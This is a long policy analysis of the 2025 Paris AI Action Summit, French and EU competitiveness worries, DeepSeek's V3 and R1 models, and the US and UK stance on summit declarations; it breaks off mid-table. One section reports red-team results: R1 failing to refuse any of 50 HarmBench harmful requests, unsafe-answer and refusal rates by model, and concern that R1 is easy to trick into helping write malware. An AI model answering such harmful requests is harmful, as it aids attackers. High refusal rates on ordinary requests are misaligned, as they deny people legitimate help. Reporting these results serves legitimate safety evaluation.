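France had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name in May 2024, and the working groups had started that summer, so Draghi's report can't have caused the Paris agenda. But the French government had had a similar worry for at least a year.

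### The French worry before Draghi

In September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up a commission to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*. Its chairs were Anne Bouverot, who later ran the Paris summit, and the economist Philippe Aghion. They gave President Macron 25 proposals on 13 March 2024. The Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024) includes a section on "the worrying weakness of France and Europe". Spreading AI through the economy was already the central aim of the second phase of France's national AI strategy, which ministers announced in late 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, according to the national audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025).

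According to Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, the commission's members largely dismissed frontier risks as hype and suggested that others were using them to justify barriers to entry. Such barriers would leave AI development to the companies that already dominated it, most of them American. As an example, the commission cited a rule in President Biden's executive order that made American cloud providers report when foreigners trained powerful models. It called this an attempt to slow foreign developers, help economic espionage and reinforce American domination. Pouget points out that the order also imposed reporting duties on American AI companies, which weakens the accusation.

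So in France two of the explanations for the drift, industrial competition and the backlash against existential-risk framing, appeared in the same document. A French official could distrust a safety agenda without studying the science of loss of control, because the agenda came from the two governments closest to the leading laboratories and looked likely to help them.

France also had a company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up that publishes many of its models for anyone to download, was worth about $2 billion according to Pouget, and more than $6 billion by February 2025 according to Neuillé. In late 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, which places heavy duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. Negotiators had added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy tried to loosen these, on the argument that the Act could put Mistral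 and similar companies out of business. Pouget thinks France "almost sank" the law, but France voted for it after pushing for amendments. France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration around the same time, so even then its support for frontier safety was stronger in diplomacy than in legislation.

Bouverot explained the change of name most plainly on a podcast in July 2024 (Washington AI Network, 2024). She said "safety" tends to focus on risks and "prevent people from being on the front foot". She chose "action" to show, after two summits, that governments weren't "just meeting to meet". Her first reason resembles the worry about competitiveness, but it could also apply to poorer countries that wanted to use AI and not merely hear about its dangers, a subject she spent more time on.

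### How France built the programme

In the same interview Bouverot said there should be no further voluntary commitments from companies. France would review the existing ones and try to turn them into technical standards, and each company would publish how well it met them. She wanted public tests of things like privacy or a model's ability in Spanish, and accepted that countries would keep national-security tests to themselves. Her main deliverable was "public interest AI", meaning help with computing power, data and training for countries without a strong AI industry. She asked what a summit about frontier models would mean for ordinary citizens, who might care more about detecting cancer.

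She also mentioned Choose France, the government's yearly event at Versailles to attract foreign investors. Officials in other European countries were asking whether she would do something similar for them at the summit. She was speaking seven months before the investment announcements in Paris and two months before Draghi's report.

Five envoys ran the five workstreams, which had more than 700 participants in total, according to the AI Action Summit's press kit. Henri Verdier, a diplomat, led the group on global governance, and Guillaume Poupard led the one on trust. A steering committee with representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions met five times to guide them. The press kit criticizes the uneven participation in the main international AI initiatives, with only seven countries taking part in all of them and 119 in none.

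Poupard's group, which included more than 20 states, about 50 civil-society organisations and around 30 companies, was responsible for safety. It had to cover cybersecurity, serious risks from malicious use, manipulated information, ethics and discrimination. Its section of the kit describes safety and security as "central to trust" and includes a promise to take stock of the companies' safety commitments, but it doesn't cover loss of control, one of the two main dangers in the Bletchley text. The omission looks deliberate because, according to Transformer, Bouverot dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" shortly before the summit and said there was no evidence for them.

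India sat on the steering committee and in all five groups, and it co-chaired the one on governance. Pouget had noted in July that India and China found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than Washington or Brussels. For France, having a large non-Western country as co-chair made the summit look less like a European project. The role also gave India a year's practice before it hosted the next summit.

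In the final programme, only one of the five workstreams, innovation and culture, dealt with competitiveness, and much of that one covered copyright and the news media. Worry about falling behind is clearer in the rest of the press kit. In his editorial, Macron calls AI a matter of "sovereignty and strategic independence", and another passage expresses hope that Europe will become a "hotbed" for future AI champions. A Business Day for investors and companies ran alongside the leaders' session.

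### Who was to pay

Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France and 35 sites ready for data centres, and declared that France was "back in the AI race", according to UnHerd (2025). RUSI describes the money as private investment. The largest pledges came from the United Arab Emirates and Brookfield, a Canadian fund manager, so a package that Macron presented as a step towards sovereignty depended heavily on foreign owners.

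The French state had put some €2.5 billion into its AI strategy since 2018, about a fortieth of the announced total. The government mainly offered investors electricity and quick permits. The kit advertises France's nuclear power, its record net electricity exports of 89 terawatt-hours in 2024, and a bill to give data centres faster planning approval and grid access. Euronews reported that Macron summed up the offer on stage as "plug, baby, plug".

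The government had reason to court investors. According to the press kit, French AI start-ups raised more than €3.2 billion in 2023 and €1.9 billion in 2024. The two years may not cover the same set of companies, since the press kit puts the number of start-ups at 590 in one place and more than 1,000 in another.

On 11 February Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, the EU's €200 billion investment plan. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) breaks the total into €50 billion of public money for digital infrastructure and €150 billion that companies said they would invest over five years.

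| Announcement | Total | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | €109 billion | Sites, permits and electricity, not cash | Nearly all of it, much from abroad |
| EU (InvestAI) | €200 billion | €50 billion | €150 billion over five years |

It is hard to establish how much of this money was new. The Commission said that its first contributions would come from existing programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund, so at least part of the €50 billion was not new. The companies' €150 billion is a statement of intent and probably includes data centres and software they would have bought anyway. eTrade for all reports a combined total of $300 billion for the summit, but this may count some investments twice, because a data centre in France could fall under both announcements.

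The investment plans were also hard to reconcile with the summit's support for sustainable AI. The press kit calls AI's energy use "untenable", citing a forecast that the sector would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023. In an article before the summit, Bouverot called for more frugal AI and announced a coalition for sustainable AI. The organisers answered that French electricity is mostly nuclear and therefore low in carbon. That addresses emissions better than frugality, since 35 new data-centre sites would add to energy use.

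### The drafts of the statement

The Paris statement's progress through Brussels is unusually well documented because the Commission needed the member states' approval to endorse it for the EU. The Commission announced on 19 November 2024 that it intended to do so. Ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December, and the Commission showed drafts to a working party of national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025), dated 4 February, describes the summit's scope as "broader" than that of the previous two and records that the text had changed to reflect governments' comments. Austria was among the governments that commented, according to the register in the Austrian Parliament's *Draft Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People*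 (2025).

All the member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February. Italy added a reservation about the public-interest platform because there were "not enough details about it", according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). No member state recorded a reservation about the missing work on severe risk, although several of these governments had promised that work at Seoul nine months earlier.

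The paragraph on trust and safety is identical in the draft of 30 January that Transformer published, the text that the Council circulated on 7 February, and the version that the French president's office issued on 11 February. All three use the verb "note" for the companies' commitments.

The only substantive change in the body of the text concerns governance. The leaked January draft only takes note of discussions in other forums. In the Council's version of 7 February, the signatories "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final text drops this sentence and returns to the January wording. The Council may have been working from a different draft, or somebody may have added the mapping and somebody else objected. The mapping exercise remained in a separate statement by Singh and Verdier, the chairs of the governance group, who could publish it without any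 government's endorsement.

These documents show that frontier risk was already absent from the text by 30 January, so the final negotiations did not remove it. American objections are also a poor explanation. The Trump administration was ten days old on that date, and the references to the environment and the United Nations, which its delegation also disliked, stayed in to the end. The hosts most likely never included severe risk, though the drafts of 14 and 21 January could prove this wrong if they contain a stronger passage.

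Jessica Galissaire, one of the experts Euronews consulted, blamed the statement's weakness on the number of countries involved. She said that when so many countries draft a text together, they look for the smallest common denominator and often end up with platitudes. That reasonably explains the vague language on jobs and inclusion, but it explains the silence on severe risk less well, because China, India and the EU had all endorsed some language on severe risk at Bletchley.

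### The French case and the critics' case

The French organisers could say they had corrected an imbalance. Bletchley had left jobs, energy and access mostly to other bodies, while Paris covered all three in its programme and statement. Nine governments founded the public-interest platform, five of them from outside Europe (Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria). Bouverot planned for governments to pay half its costs, and companies and philanthropists a quarter each. Seven African governments endorsed the statement, compared with three at Bletchley. Unions and consumer groups also got a better hearing, and the European consumer organisation BEUC is among the signatories.

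The organisers overstated their originality. According to the statement, participants discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time", but ministers at Seoul had already discussed energy use and jobs. The Paris summit gave these subjects more attention and added an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories on work. These observatories collect information, but the statement does not commit any government to act on what they find.

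Nick Moës, who runs The Future Society, an AI governance organisation that helped consult the public for the summit, told Transformer that the platform was "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward". He still wanted stronger international efforts against both systemic risks and harms to particular groups. These were the two sides of the earlier debate over AI risk, and the summit had partly addressed only one of them.

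Critics focused on the safety frameworks and risk thresholds promised at Seoul. The organisers had said they would take stock of the companies' commitments. According to RUSI, participating organisations hurriedly arranged presentations of the companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and the International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft statement contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and nothing concrete on government testing of AI systems.

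Some safety work did go ahead. The organisers held a half-day exercise on cyberattacks involving AI, with 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists expected to take part. A week before the summit, France announced its equivalent of an AI safety institute. The day before the summit opened, the Future of Life Institute backed the launch of a platform to map major AI risks, and its head, Max Tegmark, appealed to France to lead on the subject. In a report carried by The News International, Bouverot responded to this kind of appeal by saying, "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks".

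That reply is a reasonable defence of adding four subjects, and Bletchley's critics had asked for much of what Paris added. But the summit could have covered energy and jobs without dropping the Seoul promises. Poupard's group had months to work, and it included states and companies that had made those promises. The critics are right on this point, and the French organisers' only real answer is their belief that the risks were exaggerated.

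### The omnibus and the rules that stayed

At the summit, Macron promised that Europe would "simplify" its rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world", DFRLab reported. Justin Vaïsse, who heads the Paris Peace Forum, insisted in GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025) that Europeans "certainly have a right to regulate", though by then European leaders were reconsidering how much their early AI laws had held them back. The French government feared falling behind even before DeepSeek. The prime minister wrote in its *Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle* (2025) that DeepSeek, the "Chinese meteorite", had restarted the race and that France and Europe could not let themselves be left behind.

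Draghi returned to the subject in September 2025. American developers had produced 40 large foundation models the year before, Chinese developers 15 and European ones three, according to 97.9 WEVE, and he said governments had "not grasped the gravity of the moment". He also called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, according to Particle News (2025). Two months later the Commission proposed delaying those rules, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus.

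The omnibus became law on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems, most of which were due to apply from August 2026, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so it was not purely a retreat.

The worry behind the delay persisted, and Fortune (2026) reported in March 2026 that European executives still recognised Draghi's diagnosis. But some of the evidence for that diagnosis is weak. CEPA compares the 20% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2025 with a figure "closer to 80%" for the United States. Yet 18% of American firms answering the Census Bureau's question reported using AI, rising to 22% over eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI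 future* (2026). CEPA's comparison almost certainly uses two different measures. The evidence for a shortage of computing power is stronger, since CEPA puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity below 5%.

The omnibus delayed the Act's rules about recruitment software but kept the core of its rules for general-purpose models, which France had fought in 2023. Developers have had duties under these rules since August 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including misuse and loss of control, which the Paris statement had left out. This suggests that fear of falling behind had not turned Europe against frontier safety in general.

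Concern about competitiveness can explain part of this. Rules on high-risk uses reach many European companies that build or use such systems, while the rules for the most powerful models fall mainly on American developers and on very few European ones besides Mistral. A government worried about its own industry could therefore delay the first set and accept the second. But the summit isn't a reliable guide to European policy as a whole. France removed severe risk from a voluntary text while remaining bound, with the 26 other member states, by a law that regulates it.

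## January 2025: DeepSeek's releases and talk of a race

France had feared falling behind in AI for more than a year when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, gave European leaders a new example to cite. The start-up had 143 employees in January 2025 and belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Liang Wenfeng runs both companies. DeepSeek released one model in December 2024 and another on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit. By the time delegates arrived, politicians in Washington and Paris were pointing to the company as proof that AI was a race.

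### Two models and a price

The December model, V3, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard tests, according to DeepSeek. It has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text, which saves computing power. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, a weaker version of Nvidia's best processor made for the Chinese market. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company estimated that the final training run cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It said this excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments.

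R1, the January model, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3 and rewarded the model for correctly solving problems whose answers a program could check. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, a figure DeepSeek took from OpenAI's own reports. The extra training cost $294,000, according to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek released R1's weights (the trained parameters) under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, but did not release the training data.

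Pajot (2025), in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, written for the French think tank IFRI, objects that the figure of about $6 million also excluded data centres and salaries. He finds an outside estimate of $1.6 billion more plausible. That estimate assumes that DeepSeek had 10,000 of Nvidia's better H100 chips. Both figures could be right, because the first covers the rent for one training run and the second covers the investment behind a whole company. The $6 million figure has held up fairly well. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to the reported sizes of V3 and its training data, and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. If DeepSeek told the truth about the amount of data, V3's low training cost is what existing theory would have predicted.

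Investors reacted as if it were a bigger surprise. On Monday 27 January Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss by any company on Wall Street, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) puts the loss at $589 billion and the fall in the share price at 16.86%. By then DeepSeek's chatbot had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store, and that probably alarmed investors more than the cost of V3, which had been public for a month.

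The panic soon subsided. Pajot thinks DeepSeek's nationality frightened Americans more than its engineering did, and points out that they almost ignored an open reasoning model that American researchers built for less than $50. Those researchers started from a model someone else had trained, so their figure is even less comparable with a full training budget than DeepSeek's $6 million.

### What politicians took from it

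On the day of the crash, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek was a "wake-up call" for American industry, which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win", according to DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025). He also called a faster and cheaper way of building AI "a positive", as Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reported. Writing online, his AI adviser David Sacks echoed Trump's call to compete (Meyer, 2025). Sacks also argued that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI, because it had held back American companies while China imposed nothing similar on its own.

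Americans who agreed that the country had to move faster on AI disagreed about how to do it. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported calls from lawmakers and companies for tighter controls on chip exports and clearer federal standards, and thought DeepSeek had called Trump's hands-off approach into question. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for stronger export controls in an essay that month. According to Pajot, DeepSeek had either worked around the controls with weaker chips or smuggled better ones, and the controls looked leaky in both cases. But he adds that they may also have limited how good the model could become.

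Europeans were more cheerful, and heise online's *AI summit in Paris* describes them as seeing a glimmer of hope that they could catch up without American budgets. France had a candidate to do so in Mistral, which also developed open models. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a technology specialist at IFRI, compared Mistral with DeepSeek for RFI and thought Mistral's new chatbot had been very well placed at the summit. President Macron said people had thought "you always had to be bigger and stronger", but then DeepSeek had adapted OpenAI's innovations with "a more frugal approach". He concluded that "you have to be in this race", according to Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*.

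Macron's investment plan doesn't follow from that argument. If frugal methods were enough, France would need fewer data centres, but the €109 billion he announced included a gigawatt site worth €30 billion to €50 billion with backing from the United Arab Emirates. Pajot accepts that Europe still needs its own infrastructure but warns that it could fall into the American "bigger is better" trap. He would rather Europeans pooled their computing power and research.

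The size of the package looks more like a reply to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Trump announced the day after R1 came out. European technology leaders had called Stargate a "wake-up call" too, according to Sifted. In the week before the summit, an official in Macron's office told reporters that the summit came "at exactly the right time for this wake-up call for France and Europe". VOA's *France pitches AI summit as 'wake-up call' for Europe* (2025), which quotes the official, reports that Stargate and DeepSeek had both "focused minds".

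A third lesson was that cheap open models let poorer countries compete. Impakter wrote that those behind could catch up, which offered hope to the Global South. On 30 January India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers and build its own large model. Just before the Paris summit, Anne Bouverot complained that a few large companies from a few countries were driving AI, a complaint that predated DeepSeek's January releases by months.

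DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, which is partly why officials in Australia, South Korea, Italy and elsewhere moved against it. Hosting the weights domestically avoids that problem, but it doesn't remove the political slant that Pajot found in the model's answers about Tiananmen, Taiwan and the Uyghurs. The Brazilian Igarapé Institute's *DeepSeek’s Disruption* argued that the release called into question basic assumptions about digital sovereignty. A country that adapts R1 has more control than one that pays for access to ChatGPT, but it still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

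### What the shock could still change

The French had dropped "safety" from the summit's name eight months before DeepSeek released R1, and the five workstreams had been running since the previous summer. R1 could still have influenced the declaration, the speeches, the money and the American position, but there was little time.

| Date in 2025 | The race | The Paris statement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | | The European Commission shows EU governments a draft |
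| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump cancels Biden's order | |
| 21 January | Trump announces Stargate | The Commission shows a second draft |
| 23 January | Trump signs his own AI order | |
| 27 January | Nvidia's record loss | |
| 30 January | | Date of the leaked draft, which omits frontier risk |
| 10–11 February | Speeches in Paris | Final text, with the same paragraph on trust and safety |

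DeepSeek could have caused the omission of severe risk from the statement only if someone deleted the subject between 20 and 30 January, and no reporting describes such a deletion. If the 14 January draft already lacked the subject, R1 did not cause the omission. The late demands that journalists reported came from the American delegation, and RUSI, which lists them, does not connect them with DeepSeek.

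DeepSeek can't explain the American hostility to safety rules either. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order on the day R1 was released and signed his own four days before he spoke about the company. So Sacks was using DeepSeek to defend a decision Trump had already made. At most, DeepSeek made the administration more confident. DFRLab reported that Vice President Vance said in Paris that America was the leader in AI and "our administration plans to keep it that way". He could have given that speech even if there had been no Chinese model.

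Most of the French investment package was probably under negotiation before R1, since Bouverot had talked about attracting investors in July 2024 and backers rarely agree on a gigawatt data centre in two weeks. Macron may have rounded up the total or hurried some announcements after Stargate, but no published document shows that he did either.

DeepSeek had a clearer effect on what people talked about than on the programme, which kept its five themes, though the French did hold talks about inviting Liang. The South China Morning Post's *Trump’s AI ambition and China’s DeepSeek overshadow AI summit in Paris* (2025) appeared on the eve of the summit, and the Igarapé Institute described DeepSeek as a gatecrasher that had upended a carefully crafted agenda. Ursula von der Leyen told the summit that Europe could "truly lead the race" in industrial uses of AI. France had wanted a summit about opportunity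 since the spring of 2024, and after 27 January the organisers no longer had to explain why this was urgent.

### Safety rules and models that anyone can download

A fourth lesson was that safety rules cannot work if capable models are free to download, because nobody can recall the copies. V3 also exposed a weakness in rules that rely on computing power. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* estimates that training V3 took 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirty-fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order and below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A regulator who relied on either threshold alone would have missed V3.

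R1 also gave people worried about safety a stronger argument for testing. On 31 January the American company Cisco reported that R1 had blocked none of 50 harmful requests taken from HarmBench, a public collection. DeepSeek's own later tests also support this argument. The company asked several models 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics, and used a version of GPT-4o to judge the answers.

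| Model | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% |

The filter is a separate program on DeepSeek's own service. It checks users' messages for suspicious keywords and sends doubtful conversations to V3 for a decision. People who download R1 don't get the filter, so the first row applies to them unless they build their own, as DeepSeek advises in *DeepSeek-R1*. The American models were scored with whatever filters their makers run, so the fair comparison is with the second row, where R1 looks ordinary.

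These results measure whether a model refuses, not whether R1 could help anyone make a weapon, and some of R1's worst failures on HarmBench were on requests for copyrighted song lyrics. Pajot worried more about malware, since a model that reasons well and is easy to trick might help attackers write it. Measuring how much help R1 gives would have required the kind of test that ministers at Seoul had promised to agree on before the Paris summit. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul, so it had made no promise there to run such a test.

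Talk of a race also assumed that China would not restrain itself. RAND's *At the Paris AI Summit, Europe Charts Its Course* (2025) noted that China sent Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang to Paris, and China endorsed the statement that the United States refused to sign. RUSI reports that China had set up an AI Safety Association with testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai, and that the association's experts came to Paris to ask for cooperation on risk. The statement contained no obligations, and a safety association does not prove that the state would slow a national champion. Still, the Chinese experts were offering to discuss risk at a summit that had dropped the subject.

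How much a rule for frontier models can achieve depends on how far open models trail closed ones. V3 matched the May 2024 version of GPT-4o about seven months later. Amodei, a competitor, estimated in his January essay that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind American models. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, so the real gap may be wider than this estimate.

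Pajot gives distillation as one reason why the lag is short. A developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, gaining much of its ability at a small part of the cost. By his account, the method had not yet produced anything far better than the models it copied, so it helps followers more than leaders. If the lag is between three and ten months, a limit on the leading companies would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year. Governments could use that time to prepare defences, but a longer delay would require an agreement that also covered Chinese developers.

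## 2025 onward: the Trump administration and the summits

Donald Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order had required companies training the most powerful models to report to the government and share the results of their safety tests. Three days later, Trump signed his own order, whose purpose, as DFRLab quotes it, was to "enhance America's leadership", and his officials began writing an AI action plan. They had not finished it when the Paris summit opened, so the American delegation arrived without a detailed policy to replace Biden's.

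### Vance's speech in Paris

Vice President JD Vance gave what CSIS calls his first foreign address at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, the theme that had given the first summit its name. He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, objected to ideological bias in AI systems, and said AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

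Vance made two arguments against safety rules. He said restrictions would paralyse a promising technology just as it was taking off, and that the AI future would be won by building power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those with an established position in the market, so a safety rule might serve them rather than the public.

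Vance's argument about motive fits badly with the rest of his speech. He wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he wanted other countries to choose American partners, which would help the same large companies he told his audience to distrust. He also promised "big tech" and "little tech" a level playing field, but Biden's reporting duty began at a level of computing power that no small developer could afford, so cancelling it did little for them. The two laws Vance criticised by name, the EU's Digital Services Act and its data-protection regulation, regulate online content and privacy, not frontier models.

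Vance left some room for safety. He said that not all concerns about it "go out the window, but focus matters", and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that "threaten all of our people". This accepted part of what governments had said at Bletchley about misuse, but he proposed keeping the technology away from enemies and did not mention testing what it could do. He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI and not strangle it, a softer position than the administration took in New Delhi a year later.

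Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told Reuters that the speech marked an "unequivocal shift" in American policy, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. The shift was less of a break with the French hosts than it sounded. CSIS points out that Vance clearly agreed with Macron's turn away from rights and risks and towards opportunity, investment and energy. Macron argued that AI needed rules to move forward, but he also wanted to cut red tape. The United States still went on to reject the summit's statement.

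### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The American government declined to explain why it did not sign the summit declaration, according to the Law Gazette, an English legal magazine. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit* mentions American concerns about the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". CSIS heard that the delegation disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. According to RUSI, The Times reported that Washington had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

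The AI Action Summit statement matches only the first of those demands. It kept its passages on the environment and the United Nations, which are enough to explain the refusal. The statement still used the word "safety", but none of these accounts lists that among the American objections.

A source close to the organisers told Reuters that they had expected the refusal because Washington resists strict regulation. This explanation is weak because the statement regulated nothing, though it may describe the mood fairly. The new administration may also have wanted to show that it would not sign the kind of document its predecessor had signed.

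Britain objected that the declaration did not adequately address global governance and national security, though a government spokesperson told the BBC that it "agreed with much of" the text. In BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Britain joined the summit's coalition for sustainable AI and backed a separate statement on cybersecurity, so the environment was not the obstacle. A British government source told Reuters that Britain could not get specific language in the declaration changed. That suggests a drafting dispute, but the published report does not identify the language.

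Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US", a spokesperson told the BBC, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. UKAI, a British AI trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. The summit also coincided with Trump's decision to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, which affected Britain. The BBC understood that the British government would not retaliate immediately.

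The New Delhi summit tests Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris declaration. In February 2026, with Starmer still prime minister, Britain endorsed a declaration that offers no more practical clarity on global governance than the Paris text and mentions security only in general terms. If those shortcomings had been decisive in Paris, Britain had good reason to refuse again. Instead, it made the same choice as the United States at both summits. Two summits can't prove that Britain was following Washington, and ministers may simply have thought a second refusal was not worth the trouble, but the stated reason explains only the Paris decision.

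### The institute's new name and the Action Plan

According to CSIS, rumours were widespread during the Paris summit that the American AI Safety Institute would lose the word "safety" from its name. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own institute. The department told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

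Most of the frontier work therefore continued after the renaming, at least on paper. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the centre still convenes the international network of safety institutes. The government also still used the word "safe". In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", and the same guidance asked for strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy.

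Trump published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and helped design the plan, later described it as a strategy for "winning the AI race" through innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Most of it concerns faster construction, lighter regulation and exports. But it also assigned CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, and it called for research into how to interpret and control AI systems. It directed the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risk.

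The administration had thus kept testing for weapons and cyberattack risks but treated work on bias and climate as ideology. Britain had drawn a similar line when it renamed its institute. The American record on "safety" is hard to judge from speeches alone, because officials used the word for both kinds of work and attacked it mainly when they meant regulation or ideology.

### Kratsios in New Delhi

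Kratsios led the American delegation to New Delhi in February 2026. The day before the declaration appeared, he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was much more than "cosmetic". He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, maintained an atmosphere of fear. He also warned that countries could leave AI's potential unrealised, as he said they had done with nuclear power for decades.

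Kratsios also appealed to poorer countries, arguing that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies and keeps developing countries from taking full part in the AI economy. Vance had already made the point about established companies. The point about developing countries is stronger, because costly rules can delay access for countries that have little say in writing them. But the two obstacles Kratsios himself identified for developing countries were shortages of finance and technical skill, and safety rules cause neither.

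The United States then endorsed the declaration. This was compatible with Kratsios's speech because he was rejecting "bureaucracies and centralized control", and the declaration creates no regulator, reporting duty or inspections. Brookings concludes that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even as it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. In the same speech, Kratsios called for domestic rules. He said people would not adopt AI without trust, that earning it required frameworks to protect the public interest, and that governance "must be local". Governments in Paris had also linked the benefits of AI to trust. Kratsios agreed but wanted each country to build trust through its own laws.

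The declaration also suited the delegation's aim of selling American AI. Governments at the New Delhi summit wanted computing power, skills and wider use of AI, and American companies could supply much of this. Kratsios argued that no country can realistically build every part of an AI system, so each should buy the best components now and run them within its own borders while its own companies develop. He called this "real AI sovereignty". According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, it means in practice adopting American chips, models and infrastructure under local control.

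The American offer included money and staff. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new World Bank fund, financing from the Export-Import Bank and other agencies, and a plan to include partner countries' leading AI companies in American export packages. Peace Corps volunteers would help install the technology. Kratsios reminded his hosts that Trump had repealed Biden's rules on AI exports, which had put India in what he called a "supposed second tier". He also said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Faster adoption abroad would probably bring those platforms more customers.

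Kratsios also said in his speech that putting one's own people first does not mean joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic". That is harder to reconcile with the endorsement, because the phrase reasonably describes a declaration containing only two promises about the signatories' own conduct. He did not mention the declaration, and the White House left it out of its summary of the American programme at the summit. The administration seems to have endorsed it quietly, probably as a courtesy to a host whose market it wanted.

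A second refusal to sign would also have weakened Kratsios's pitch to other countries to build public services on American systems. TIME's report from New Delhi, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), describes delegates from Europe, Canada and India who were worried about depending on American technology after Trump had threatened to take Greenland by force and cast doubt on NATO. The host's text was voluntary, so signing it placed no obligations on the United States.

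### Paris and New Delhi compared

The table shows why it is not enough to say that the United States declined to endorse a text that mentioned safety at one summit and endorsed a text that did not at the other.

| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Refused | Endorsed |
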